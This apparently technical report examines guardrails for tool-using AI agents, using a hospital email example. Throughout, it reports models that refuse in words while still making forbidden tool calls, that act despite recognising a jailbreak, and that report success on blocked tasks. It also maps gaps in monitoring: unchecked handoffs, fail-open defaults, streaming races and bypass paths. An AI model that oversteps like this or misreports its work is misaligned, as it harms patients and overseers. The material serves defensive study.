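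Microsoft's spotlighting feature marks documents and rewrites them in Base64 so that the model trusts them less than the user's words. Microsoft warned in June 2026 that this uses more tokens, can push large documents over the input limit and occasionally makes the model mention the encoding in its reply. The model may still follow an instruction in a marked document. A text filter that doesn't decode Base64, such as Model Armor, has to run before the rewriting.

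Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about where spotlighting works. According to its overview, the feature is unsupported for agents and unsupported controls have no effect, but a guided setup Microsoft published the same month enables it for agents that call tools. A builder who relies on spotlighting should test whether it is active.

### Scanning tool traffic

AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* (August 2026) shows, with working code, how to check tool arguments and results that the guardrail would otherwise miss. The application calls the guardrail separately at three points: before the model receives a request, before a tool runs and after the tool returns. It submits the tool's arguments and results as plain text, so the personal-data filter can read them.

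The sample code still leaves several gaps:

- It checks an argument only if it is a text string at the top level of the call. A patient number stored as a numeral would skip the check, and so would an email body nested inside a larger object.
- It checks each argument on its own. AWS's guidance for the personal-data filter advises against submitting single words or short phrases, because the filter needs context. Without the field name, ten digits could be almost anything.
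- It reads only the text in a tool result and ignores any images.
- It checks tool results under the guardrail's output settings. AWS's sample configuration for images turns the prompt-attack filter off for outputs, so a builder who combined the two samples would scan the letter for violence but not for injected instructions.

A builder can fix all of these, for instance by checking the whole call as one labelled text and applying the input settings to anything a tool returns. The remaining drawback is mostly delay. If each tool call needs a check before and after it, a task with n tool calls needs 2n + 2 checks, including one on the user's request and one on the final answer. Matsuzaki's test had two calls, and its six checks added about 10.4 seconds. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds per checkpoint, or 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for six. These figures don't show which product is more efficient,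 because the products do different work, and Datadog's evaluates the conversation as well as the new text. The added delay might tempt a builder to leave some checks out.

Scanning also produces false alarms. A hospital's security bulletin about prompt injection may quote the kind of sentence the detector looks for, and if the detector blocks the bulletin, the clerk can't get a summary of it.

### Checking what leaves

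Some outgoing channels are easy to overlook. AWS's guardrails exclude reasoning blocks, the working text that some models produce before an answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (July 2026). An application that displays or stores this text therefore needs another check. AWS's logs of model calls aren't masked either. If the hospital enables these logs, they keep the original request, and the guardrail's trace contains the personal detail it detected. Links need more than a reputation check, because a link to a respectable site can still have a patient number in its address. Model Armor's link scanner looks only for malicious sites, and only among the first 256 links it finds.

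Fixed rules can handle much of the checking for the hospital's email tool. Software can compare the recipient with a list of internal addresses and search every field of the call for patient numbers. It can also hold any image addressed to an outsider until a staff member has looked at it. This review could stop the wristband photograph, but it would also delay a legitimate picture of a wound sent to a specialist. On a busy ward, some staff will also approve images without opening them.

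## Why a model that refuses in words may still call the tool

The model's own refusals are also a guardrail. When the model refuses in a plain chat, no harmful answer appears. Once the model has tools, a single response can contain both text for the user and a tool call for the orchestration layer, which normally runs any well-formed call without checking the text. The hospital's clerk could read that the assistant can't send patient details to another clinic while the mail server is already delivering them.

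### Refusals and calls in the same run

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured this mismatch in six leading models in February 2026. Each model played an assistant in one of six regulated settings, such as a drug trial or a law firm, with four or five mock tools that returned planted personal data. Most requests for forbidden data used known jailbreak techniques, and some legitimate requests served as controls. With three system prompts, two wordings and repeated runs, the test produced 17,420 usable results.

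For a run x, let F(x) be the set of forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. Cartagena and Teixeira define four measures:

- The run is safe at the tool level if F(x) is empty.
- It is safe in text if the final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted data.
- It is a gap if it is safe in text but F(x) is not empty.
- It is a leak if F(x) is not empty and planted data appears in the reply.

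A forbidden call counts as a leak only if planted data also appears in the reply, so a patient number found only in a tool argument doesn't count. This matters because some of GPT-5.2's replies showed placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" while its tool arguments contained the real values, including dates of birth.

The three system prompts shared a base text, and the neutral version added nothing else. The safety version told the model to verify that a request was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of making the call. The third version encouraged tool use and told the model to call the relevant tools before responding. The table shows the percentage of runs without a forbidden call, excluding the legitimate requests. The last column covers only runs in which the model called at least one tool.

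| Model | Neutral | Safety | Encouraging tool use | Neutral, runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 11 |

A few sentences in the system prompt changed GPT-5.2's safe rate by 57 percentage points, so a builder who tests a model under one prompt learns little about how it will behave when deployed under another. DeepSeek's safe rate unexpectedly rose under the prompt that encouraged tool use, mainly because the model made no tool call in 35 per cent of those runs, up from 7 per cent. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

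Even under the safety prompt, 219 of roughly 4,500 runs (about 5 per cent) combined a refusal in the final reply with a forbidden tool call. All six models had such runs. Nearly half came from the legal scenarios, where words like "privilege" reliably led models to refuse in writing. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final replies, and in 211 of those runs (79.3 per cent) it had attempted a forbidden call. Claude had done so in 7.2 per cent of the runs where it refused.

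The order of events helps explain the 79.3 per cent. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after all the tool calls, so a model could fetch a record, read it and then decline to pass it on. The prompt had told the model to gather information first, so a call followed by a refusal is roughly what one would expect. How serious this is for the hospital depends on the tool. If the model refuses after looking up a record, the identifiers stay inside the hospital, but if the tool sends email, the message has already gone out by the time the model refuses.

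The last column of the table complicates the comparison between models. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74 per cent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models' safe rates fall to between 11 and 24 per cent, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about the policy. The results don't establish this, because the requests were all for forbidden data. Making no call was often the right response, and leaving those runs out discards most of the successful refusals. Distinguishing caution from a general reluctance to use tools would require knowing how often Claude used them for legitimate requests. The low rates are still a warning for builders, because once a model began calling tools on a forbidden request, it seldom kept to the permitted ones.

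In a third of the runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls and masked personal data in the results. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks in every model, by between 6 and 31 percentage points. It did not detectably reduce attempts, although the test could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points. The design made that result almost inevitable, because a model had no sign of the blocking until the software rejected a forbidden call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira offer only preliminary observations on how models behave after a rejection. Some models stopped, others kept trying, and in extreme cases a model reported success on a task that the software had blocked.

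In one transcript, Claude's written reasoning identified a request as a jailbreak and listed reasons not to comply. Claude then issued calls to read four production credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The software blocked the calls in that run, but if the tools had relied on the model to refuse, neither layer would have stopped them. A keyword classifier found that Claude acknowledged the risk and continued to act in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs, though Cartagena and Teixeira call the classification exploratory.

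Newer models have since appeared, so these rates describe systems of early 2026.

### The same request with and without tools

A model can also fail without contradicting itself, by refusing a request in chat but carrying it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set of three prompts had a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure in the wording. Half of the sets were harmful, which gave 384 harmful requests for each of five open models. Fixed rules marked a call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

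Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let T_R be the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat. Then:

Δ = (number of requests in T_R that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (number of requests in T_R)

In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 75.3 per cent of the 384 requests, or about 289. When given tools and ordinary wording, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, so Δ ≈ 150 ÷ 289 ≈ 0.52.

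This figure alone doesn't show whether the chat refusal made any difference. For comparison, the rate for requests that the model didn't refuse can be calculated from the reported rates. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 54.4 per cent of all 384 requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 on requests it refused in chat leaves about 59 unsafe calls among the 95 it didn't refuse, or 62 per cent. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other models.

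| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call on requests it had refused in chat. The risk roughly halved for Llama but fell by only about a sixth for Qwen. Some of the refusal behaviour therefore carries over to tools, but a builder can't tell how much from the chat refusal rate, which was the same for both models. Command R7B's figures are low because it called a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

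A safety system prompt lowered conditioned divergence in all five models, from 0.25 to 0.03 in Gemma but only from 0.63 to 0.39 in Qwen. A system prompt encouraging tool use raised divergence in Mistral and Command R7B and lowered it slightly in the other three.

All these numbers may reflect the wording of the prompts as well as the presence of tools, because the chat prompts never mention tools, while the prompts with tools ask for particular ones. A request to look up a record with a named tool may sound more routine than a general request for private information, so the model might have treated it differently even without a tool. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

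*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) used identical prompts to compare models with and without tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Two models broke no rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85 per cent of cases once they could use tools. This comparison still combines two changes, because a model that gains a tool both sees a description of it and becomes able to use it.

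Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the two. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents, left each task's text unchanged, and varied the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open models in these steps:

1. With no tools and an instruction to answer in prose, the models refused between 73 and nearly 100 per cent of the harmful tasks.
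2. Telling a model that it was an autonomous agent, still without tools, had no consistent effect.
3. Listing the relevant tools, but still asking for an answer in prose, lowered refusal by 6 to 39 percentage points compared with chat. If the system prompt also told the model to issue tool calls, the drop was 9 to 55 points.
4. Listing the tools and asking the model to use them lowered refusal by 16 to 84 points compared with chat.

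Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 per cent of the tasks in chat, 55 per cent once the tools were listed and 10 per cent when it was told to use them. Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell less, from 94 to 87 and then 78 per cent. Adding an email tool to the hospital assistant may therefore weaken its refusals even before anyone asks it to send an email.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. In chat, another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Once tools were present, software checked whether the model had called the task's target function, so the scoring changed at the same step where refusals began to fall. The chat figures may also overstate how often the models refused because a task was harmful. In chat, they also refused between 23 and 61 per cent of the benign tasks, and most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful tasks gave no reason. The tasks ask for actions, so some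 of these refusals may have been because the models had no tools.

### A refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside their five models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier research had suggested that one direction in this space of numbers largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, they recorded the activations just before the model began its answer, averaged them separately for harmful and benign chat prompts, and took the difference:

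r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

For a new prompt with activations x, the refusal signal is the projection r · x. A high value means the prompt resembles the harmful chat prompts, which the models usually refused.

The signal was weaker with tools than in chat for four of the five models, all except Llama. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that, 76 to 86 per cent of the time, a random prompt that led to an unsafe call had a weaker signal than a random prompt that didn't.

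If the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. In each run with tools, Gupta and colleagues reset the signal to its value for the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13 per cent of Llama's unsafe calls, 20 per cent of Mistral's, 24 per cent of Qwen's and 34 per cent of Command R7B's. It stopped 90 per cent of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few to begin with. In most cases where the reset stopped an unsafe call, the model made no call instead of a safer one. At least 80 per cent of the calls that remained were unsafe.

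Strengthening the signal further had the same drawback. At the highest setting that still gave coherent output, Qwen's unsafe calls fell from 54 to 24 per cent of harmful requests, but its tool use on benign requests also fell, from 66 to 48 per cent. A mild setting worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27 to 17 per cent without changing benign use. No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls without badly damaging ordinary work. The signal seems to affect whether the model acts more than which action it chooses.

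The direction may not be a refusal signal. When Gupta and colleagues removed it, refusals in chat fell in three models but rose in Gemma and in Qwen, where they went from 78 to 94 per cent. Rodríguez and colleagues built a direction in the same way, from harmful and benign requests, but treat it as a measure of harm. In their models, adding tools shifted the activations no more along this direction than along randomly chosen ones. The weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues found may therefore be part of a general shift that comes with any large change to the prompt.

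The Rodríguez study suggests a different explanation. A direction learned from chat prompts could still separate harmful from benign requests when tools were present, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, so the information about harm hadn't disappeared. But in all eight models, a request had to register as more harmful with tools than in chat before the model refused it half the time. The gap between chat and tools was widest for the requests that registered as least harmful. If this holds for other policies, the hospital's policy is a difficult one, because a request to email a blood test with the patient's name on it sounds like everyday work.

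### A refusal written beside the call

*Mind the GAP* did not show whether the models had called a tool to investigate and refused only after reading the result. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examined the text a model writes in the same turn as the call, before any result arrives. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of the 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page.

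When models called the tool on a harmful request, they also refused in writing 33.6 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from zero in Mistral-7B, which made only 23 such calls, to 46.6 per cent in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The models wrote these refusals before they had seen the page, so they can't have read it first and then refused.

Refusing in words often didn't prevent a harmful final answer either. After Mistral-Nemo-12B had fetched the page, a judge model rated 86.8 per cent of its final answers as harmful. Since 46.6 per cent of its calls came with a refusal, at least 33 per cent of its calls must have had both a refusal and a harmful final answer.

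Gupta and colleagues give two examples of Gemma-3-27B refusing in words while still calling the tool. In one, the model wrote that it couldn't retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, and asked for the patient's ID. The same turn contained a call to retrieve the record, with a made-up ID and the option for protected health information switched on. In the other, the model wrote that it had only simulated a search of privileged legal files and would not carry it out, but the log contained the call. The model may have meant the call as an illustration, but software that dispatches calls by their format would treat it as a request.

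A builder could have the orchestration layer hold any tool call that comes with a refusal. Based on Nawal and colleagues' figures, this would catch about a third of the harmful calls, since the rest came without a refusal. It would also hold some legitimate calls. When the hospital's clerk asks for an anonymous summary, a sensible reply is "I can't include the patient's name, but I've prepared the email", and a simple refusal detector would stop that email. A check on the recipient and message doesn't depend on what the model writes alongside the call.

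Counting only tool calls can be misleading in the other direction. Nawal and colleagues split the total rate of harmful answers into two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8 per cent of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But every answer after a call was harmful, and so were 64.5 per cent of the answers it gave from its own knowledge. Its overall rate of harmful answers was therefore 0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67 per cent, the third highest in the study. This matters less for the hospital, because the model can obtain patient records only through a tool or from the conversation.

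The models did distinguish harmful requests from benign ones when deciding whether to call the tool. They called it at least 95 per cent of the time when asked to summarise the same pages, compared with 8 to 90 per cent for the harmful requests. Adding a safety warning and a more restrictive tool description reduced harmful calls by a further 14 percentage points on average in the six models with complete results. Between 6 and 72 per cent of the harmful requests still led to a call, depending on the model, and the rate rose slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

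### Whether refusal training carries over to tools

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that the mismatch begins in training. Human raters mostly judge written answers, so training may shape what a model writes more than which tools it calls. They describe writing and tool calling as partly separate pathways, but their own results limit how separate the two can be, because a written safety instruction raised GPT-5.2's safe rate at the tool level by 42 points.

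Nawal and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool or a tool call. If the pathways were fully separate, this training would not have changed tool use.

It reduced harmful calls in three models and left benign tool use mostly intact. The rate of harmful calls fell from 70 to 51 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 85 to 30 in Hermes-3-8B and from 90 to 28 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, while all three still called the tool on at least 94 per cent of benign requests. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of tool calls on benign requests fell to 81 per cent.

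The same training broke the other three models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool, while Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call text and called the tool on 99 per cent of the harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues ran one training recipe once per model, so they can't say whether a gentler version would have avoided these failures. They also tested only small models and a tool that reads pages. Fetching a page changes nothing outside the system, and a model might respond differently to a tool that sends email or moves money.

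In the three successes, training on words alone cut harmful calls by as much as 61 points, which is evidence against a strict separation between written refusals and tool calls. But more than a quarter of the harmful requests still led to a call in each of the three, so a written refusal doesn't reliably indicate what the model will do.

Other researchers train models on tool use itself. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several such methods. AgentAlign trains on both refusals of harmful agent tasks and worked examples of benign tasks that take several tool calls, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools in general. Another method trains a model in a sandbox to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Asking for confirmation would suit the hospital's email, provided the clerk has the authority to confirm it.

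These methods have mostly covered agents whose tools have names and defined arguments, so the trainer can label each call as safe or unsafe. When an agent works by clicking and typing on a screen, its actions can't be labeled this way, because the same click can open a patient's record or send it.

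## Which steps of a workflow a guardrail covers

A builder who can't rely on the model's refusals can put checks around it, but each check runs only at certain steps of the workflow. OpenAI sets out these steps clearly for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building applications in which several agents share a task. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the SDK has three kinds of check:

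- An input guardrail belongs to an agent and runs only if that agent is the first in the chain.
- An output guardrail also belongs to an agent, and runs only if that agent produces the final answer.
- A tool guardrail belongs to a function tool, which is a tool that the builder has written as ordinary code. It can run before and after each call to that tool.

A builder can therefore attach an input guardrail to the second agent in a chain, where it will never run. OpenAI attaches these guardrails to agents because different agents often need different checks. This works for rules about what a user may type or read, but not for the hospital's rule, which an agent is most likely to break in the middle of the chain.

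### Three agents and one email

Suppose the hospital splits its assistant into three agents. A reception agent reads the clerk's request, a records agent finds the blood results, and a correspondence agent emails the summary and reports back to the clerk. Each transfer of the conversation from one agent to the next is called a handoff. The records agent can also search the web with a hosted tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

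The builder gives every agent an input guardrail against injected instructions and an output guardrail against leaked identifiers. The builder also adds a tool guardrail to the lookup tool but forgets to add one to the email tool.

| Step | Check that runs |
|---|---|
| 1. The clerk's message reaches the reception agent | Reception agent's input guardrail |
| 2. The reception agent hands off to the records agent | None |
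| 3. The records agent reads the conversation | None |
| 4. The records agent calls the lookup tool | Tool guardrail |
| 5. The lookup tool returns the record | Tool guardrail |
| 6. The records agent searches the web for the specialist's address | None |
| 7. The search results come back | None |
| 8. The records agent hands off to the correspondence agent | None |
| 9. The correspondence agent reads the conversation | None |
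| 10. The correspondence agent calls the email tool | None |
| 11. The email tool confirms delivery | None |
| 12. The correspondence agent replies to the clerk | Correspondence agent's output guardrail |

The builder wrote six guardrails for the agents, but only two run. Eight of the twelve steps have no check, and two of those can break the hospital's rule directly. The email to the other clinic could include a patient's name, and so could the agent's web search query.

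Adding a tool guardrail to the email tool fixes step 10. OpenAI likewise recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The web search is harder to cover, because tool guardrails don't apply to hosted tools. The builder could instead write a function tool that calls a search service and attach a guardrail to it. Tool guardrails also don't apply to handoffs or to the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files, according to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of its guardrail guide, as of May 2026.

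These boundaries change as the SDK develops. In August 2026, Arcjet, a company that sells its own guardrails, reported that, according to OpenAI's guide, tool guardrails could now cover tools from local MCP servers if the builder configures them, but still did not cover hosted MCP tools. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends local or private MCP servers for builders who want their own software to handle filtering or approvals.

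The builder could also keep the reception agent in charge and have it call the other two agents as tools. The SDK has no direct way to put tool guardrails on such a call. OpenAI also doesn't specify in the guide whether an agent called this way counts as the first agent in a run of its own, so the builder should test whether that agent's input guardrail runs.

OpenAI's separate Guardrails library adds ready-made checks to agents and sets where each one runs. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* (November 2025 version), the library runs its prompt-injection detector around every tool call, but its personal-data check only on the agent's input and output. A hospital that turned on the personal-data check might reasonably assume that it covered the email, but it would cover only the clerk's message and the final reply.

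Amazon's arrangement leaves different steps unchecked. An administrator can require Bedrock Guardrails on every model call in an AWS account, which would add a check at steps 3 and 9, because each agent has to call the model to read the conversation. This requirement does not cover tool calls, so the email would need its own check.

Human approval in the Agents SDK covers more steps of a workflow than its agent-level guardrails do. If a builder marks the email tool as needing approval, the run pauses before the tool executes, even if the call comes after a handoff or from a nested agent.

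### Verdicts that arrive late

Even at a step that has a guardrail, the verdict can come too late. By default, an input guardrail in the Agents SDK starts at the same time as the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail objects. If the guardrail needs g seconds and the agent takes t seconds to start its first action, the guardrail can prevent that action only if:

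g < t

Turning off parallel execution makes the agent wait for the verdict, which removes the race but adds g seconds to every request. In the three-agent workflow, the email comes so late that even a slow input guardrail will normally have finished. An assistant that sends an email as its first action leaves the guardrail much less time to finish. A builder can't rely on average times, because the condition has to hold even when the guardrail's server is busy.

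The order of checks is easy to get wrong in OpenAI's Guardrails library because its "input" stage runs in parallel with the model, according to the *Quickstart*. Checks that must finish before the model starts belong in a separate stage called "preflight". The library's streaming page describes both stages as running before the output, so a builder who needs a check to block should use preflight and confirm the order in a log.

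Streaming creates the same race for output checks. Most chat applications display an answer as the model writes it, so that the user isn't left waiting. A check on the complete answer therefore can't finish before the user has read the beginning. With streaming on, the library runs its output checks while it displays the text, and forbidden content may appear briefly before a check stops it, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. With streaming off, which is the default, the user sees nothing until every check has finished.

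AWS offers two modes for streaming answers, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In synchronous mode, it holds back each piece of the answer until the guardrail has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends the pieces immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. AWS warns that asynchronous mode doesn't support masking sensitive information, which makes it unsuitable for a hospital that relies on masking.

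NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails buffers streamed text and checks it when the buffer reaches a set size. If the developer has chosen to stream text before checking it, the user may already have the objectionable text when the error message arrives, and NVIDIA leaves it to the application to handle this. Portkey, which sells a gateway for model traffic, calls its output checks on streamed answers "informational only". The result arrives with the last piece of the stream, and handling it is left to the application.

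An application can delete text from the screen after a check flags it. That may be enough for an insult or a wrong answer, but it doesn't help when a patient's name has been shown to someone outside the hospital, because that person has already seen it. If the text goes to another program, that program may already have acted on it.

### When the check itself fails

A guardrail that calls a model over the network can fail because the server is down, the account has reached its rate limit, or someone mistyped the model's name. The application then has no verdict and must either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

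OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a check can't run, the library reports that the check wasn't triggered, just as it would for a clean pass, and continues. Setting raise_guardrail_errors to true makes the library raise an error instead, and the application can then stop. The setting doesn't change what happens when a check runs and finds a violation.

OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe" and the strict setting "Fail-Secure". A security engineer could misread the first label, because Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for the opposite, a system that refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. The default is dangerous when a fault is permanent. If a builder misspells the name of the guardrail's model, every check will fail to run, every request will go through, and anyone who looks only at the verdicts will think the traffic is clean.

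Failing open also lowers coverage. If a check is supposed to run on every email but fails to run on 2 per cent of them, those emails go out unchecked and coverage drops to 98 per cent. Failing closed blocks those emails instead, including some legitimate ones.

Which is better depends on the action. Let p be the probability that an action arriving during a failure violates the policy, H the cost of letting a violation through, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Failing closed is the better choice if:

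p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose a leaked record does a thousand times as much harm as a delayed email. Failing closed then makes sense if more than about one email in a thousand would break the rule. The usual rate of violations can be a poor estimate of the rate during a failure, however, because an attacker who can make the check fail will act when it does. This is a good reason to fail closed wherever outsiders can affect the load on the check or the text it processes.

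The hospital's email tool should clearly fail closed. But a record lookup keeps the identifiers inside the hospital, and blocking it could delay treatment, so the builder might allow the lookup and log the missing verdict. Other rules, such as who may read which record, should still apply.

For actions that can wait, human review is a middle course. The Agents SDK can store a paused run and resume it once a person has approved or rejected the call, so an email without a verdict could go to a reviewer. The reviewer may also be unavailable, and for authorised cybersecurity work OpenAI advises failing closed if the review times out. The same rule would suit the hospital's email.

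Developers also have to decide what happens after a guardrail blocks something. When a tool check in OpenAI's library finds a violation, it rejects the call by default but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. This is friendlier than the stricter option of ending the run, but it also lets the agent try something else.

### When another model answers

Even when every check runs on time, the application may use a different model from the one the builder tested. Many applications have a router, which chooses a model for each request, or a fallback, which sends a request to a second model if the first fails or refuses to answer. The system prompt, filters and tools stay the same, but the models differ in which requests they refuse.

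Recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to retry the request on another model. The builder can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one according to the type of risk. For some types Anthropic recommends no fallback, and in the default mode the refusal then stands. The retry happens only when a classifier declines the request, not when the model writes a refusal itself.

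Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to what that model can do, so this isn't a flaw in its own policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can give less help to someone planning harm. That reasoning works for dangers that grow with a model's ability, but it doesn't carry over to the hospital's rule, because any model that can use the email tool can email a patient's name. For that rule, the weaker model may be no safer, and it could be worse if it follows the system prompt less reliably.

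Some details of the fallback matter for the surrounding checks:

- The retry can happen inside a single request to Anthropic's servers, so the orchestration layer has no opportunity to run a check between the refusal and the second attempt.
- After a fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. The response names the model that answered, but the builder has to log that name to notice.
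- A classifier can decline partway through a streamed answer. Anthropic tells builders to drop any unfinished tool work of this kind from the conversation, but software that runs each tool call as soon as it arrives may already have executed one.

Content the user didn't type can also trigger a classifier. In Anthropic's own chat product, the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also read files, search results, stored memory and content from connected services, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless life-science work can trigger its biology classifier. If a hospital clerk's conversation includes a microbiology report, the report could plausibly change which model handles the rest of the conversation.

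Gateways often handle a refusal the same way as an outage. By default, any error can make OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models, try the next model on the builder's list. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* includes moderation flags among these errors, along with rate limits and downtime. A builder who wrote the list to keep the service running may not realise that it also sends flagged requests to another model. LiteLLM, another gateway, has a separate fallback type for content-policy errors, which at least lets a builder choose a different substitute model for them.

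Under Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 made forbidden calls in far more runs than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fallback from Claude to DeepSeek could therefore have changed the hospital's risk more than most filter adjustments would.

Choosing a safe substitute is also hard. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. The safest model overall gave a harmful response to 3.3 per cent of the requests. They then simulated a builder who picks the safest model on some categories and later receives requests from others. The chosen model gave harmful responses 11.3 per cent of the time on the unseen categories, even though in each test at least one model in the pool gave none. When the builder had only two models to choose from, the average was 23.0 per cent.

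Routing each request separately did somewhat better, lowering the 11.3 per cent to 8.2 per cent. In small pools it rarely made a difference, because the router usually sent every request to the model the builder would have picked anyway. The safest model also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, so a builder who uses it as the fallback will annoy more users. In a separate calculation from logged agent runs under attack, sending flagged requests to a fallback could raise or lower the estimated harm, depending on the fallback model.

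These results mostly concern harmful answers in chat, so they don't give a leak rate for the hospital. They suggest testing every permitted substitute on the hospital's own cases, including types of request that weren't used to choose it. A check on the email's recipient and contents gives the same protection whichever model wrote the call.

### Measuring coverage with guardscope

The trace of the three agents came from documentation, which can be out of date or wrong. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a framework that measures which actions a run-time control actually checks. It starts from a list of 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect. Some are tool calls to a remote or local server. Others include a tool that writes a file directly, a program that opens its own network connection, a background process that keeps running after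 the call that started it has ended, and a job scheduled to run later.

For each path, an action has one of three outcomes. A control checks it if the action crosses an enforcement point, the place where the control can apply its decision. Something outside the policy prevents it if, for instance, the network blocks the connection. Otherwise the action bypasses the control. Toyoda and colleagues worked out the expected outcome for every path under eight designs, which differ in where the control sits. Counting the entries in their matrix gives these totals:

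| Position of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Same again, with local tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Agent software's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
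| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles nearly every file, process and network operation. A control there can cover far more paths than the others, but it has much less information about each action. A gateway can read the text of an email call, while a kernel monitor records only that a process connected to the mail server, without the message or the tool's name. The monitor also records activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. For the hospital's rule, a kernel control could block connections to unapproved addresses but couldn't distinguish an anonymous summary from one that includes names.

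The framework first analyses a control's source code and predicts which paths it can check. It then tests the control in a running system:

1. The framework starts the system and sends one action that the policy must deny. The test continues only if the control denies it, because a control that hasn't finished loading would otherwise look as if the actions had bypassed it.
2. It replays 15 fixed actions through the agent software. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
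3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened on the machine.
4. The framework compares this record with the control's own log. An action that took effect without a logged decision counts as bypassed. A denial counts only if the kernel record confirms that the action never happened.

The last step finds the actions that are missing from the control's own log.

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with the agent program Pi. They repeated the basic gateway design with OpenClaw and got identical counts. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and agentgateway at the gateway, Pi's own permission checks and policy engine, and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel.

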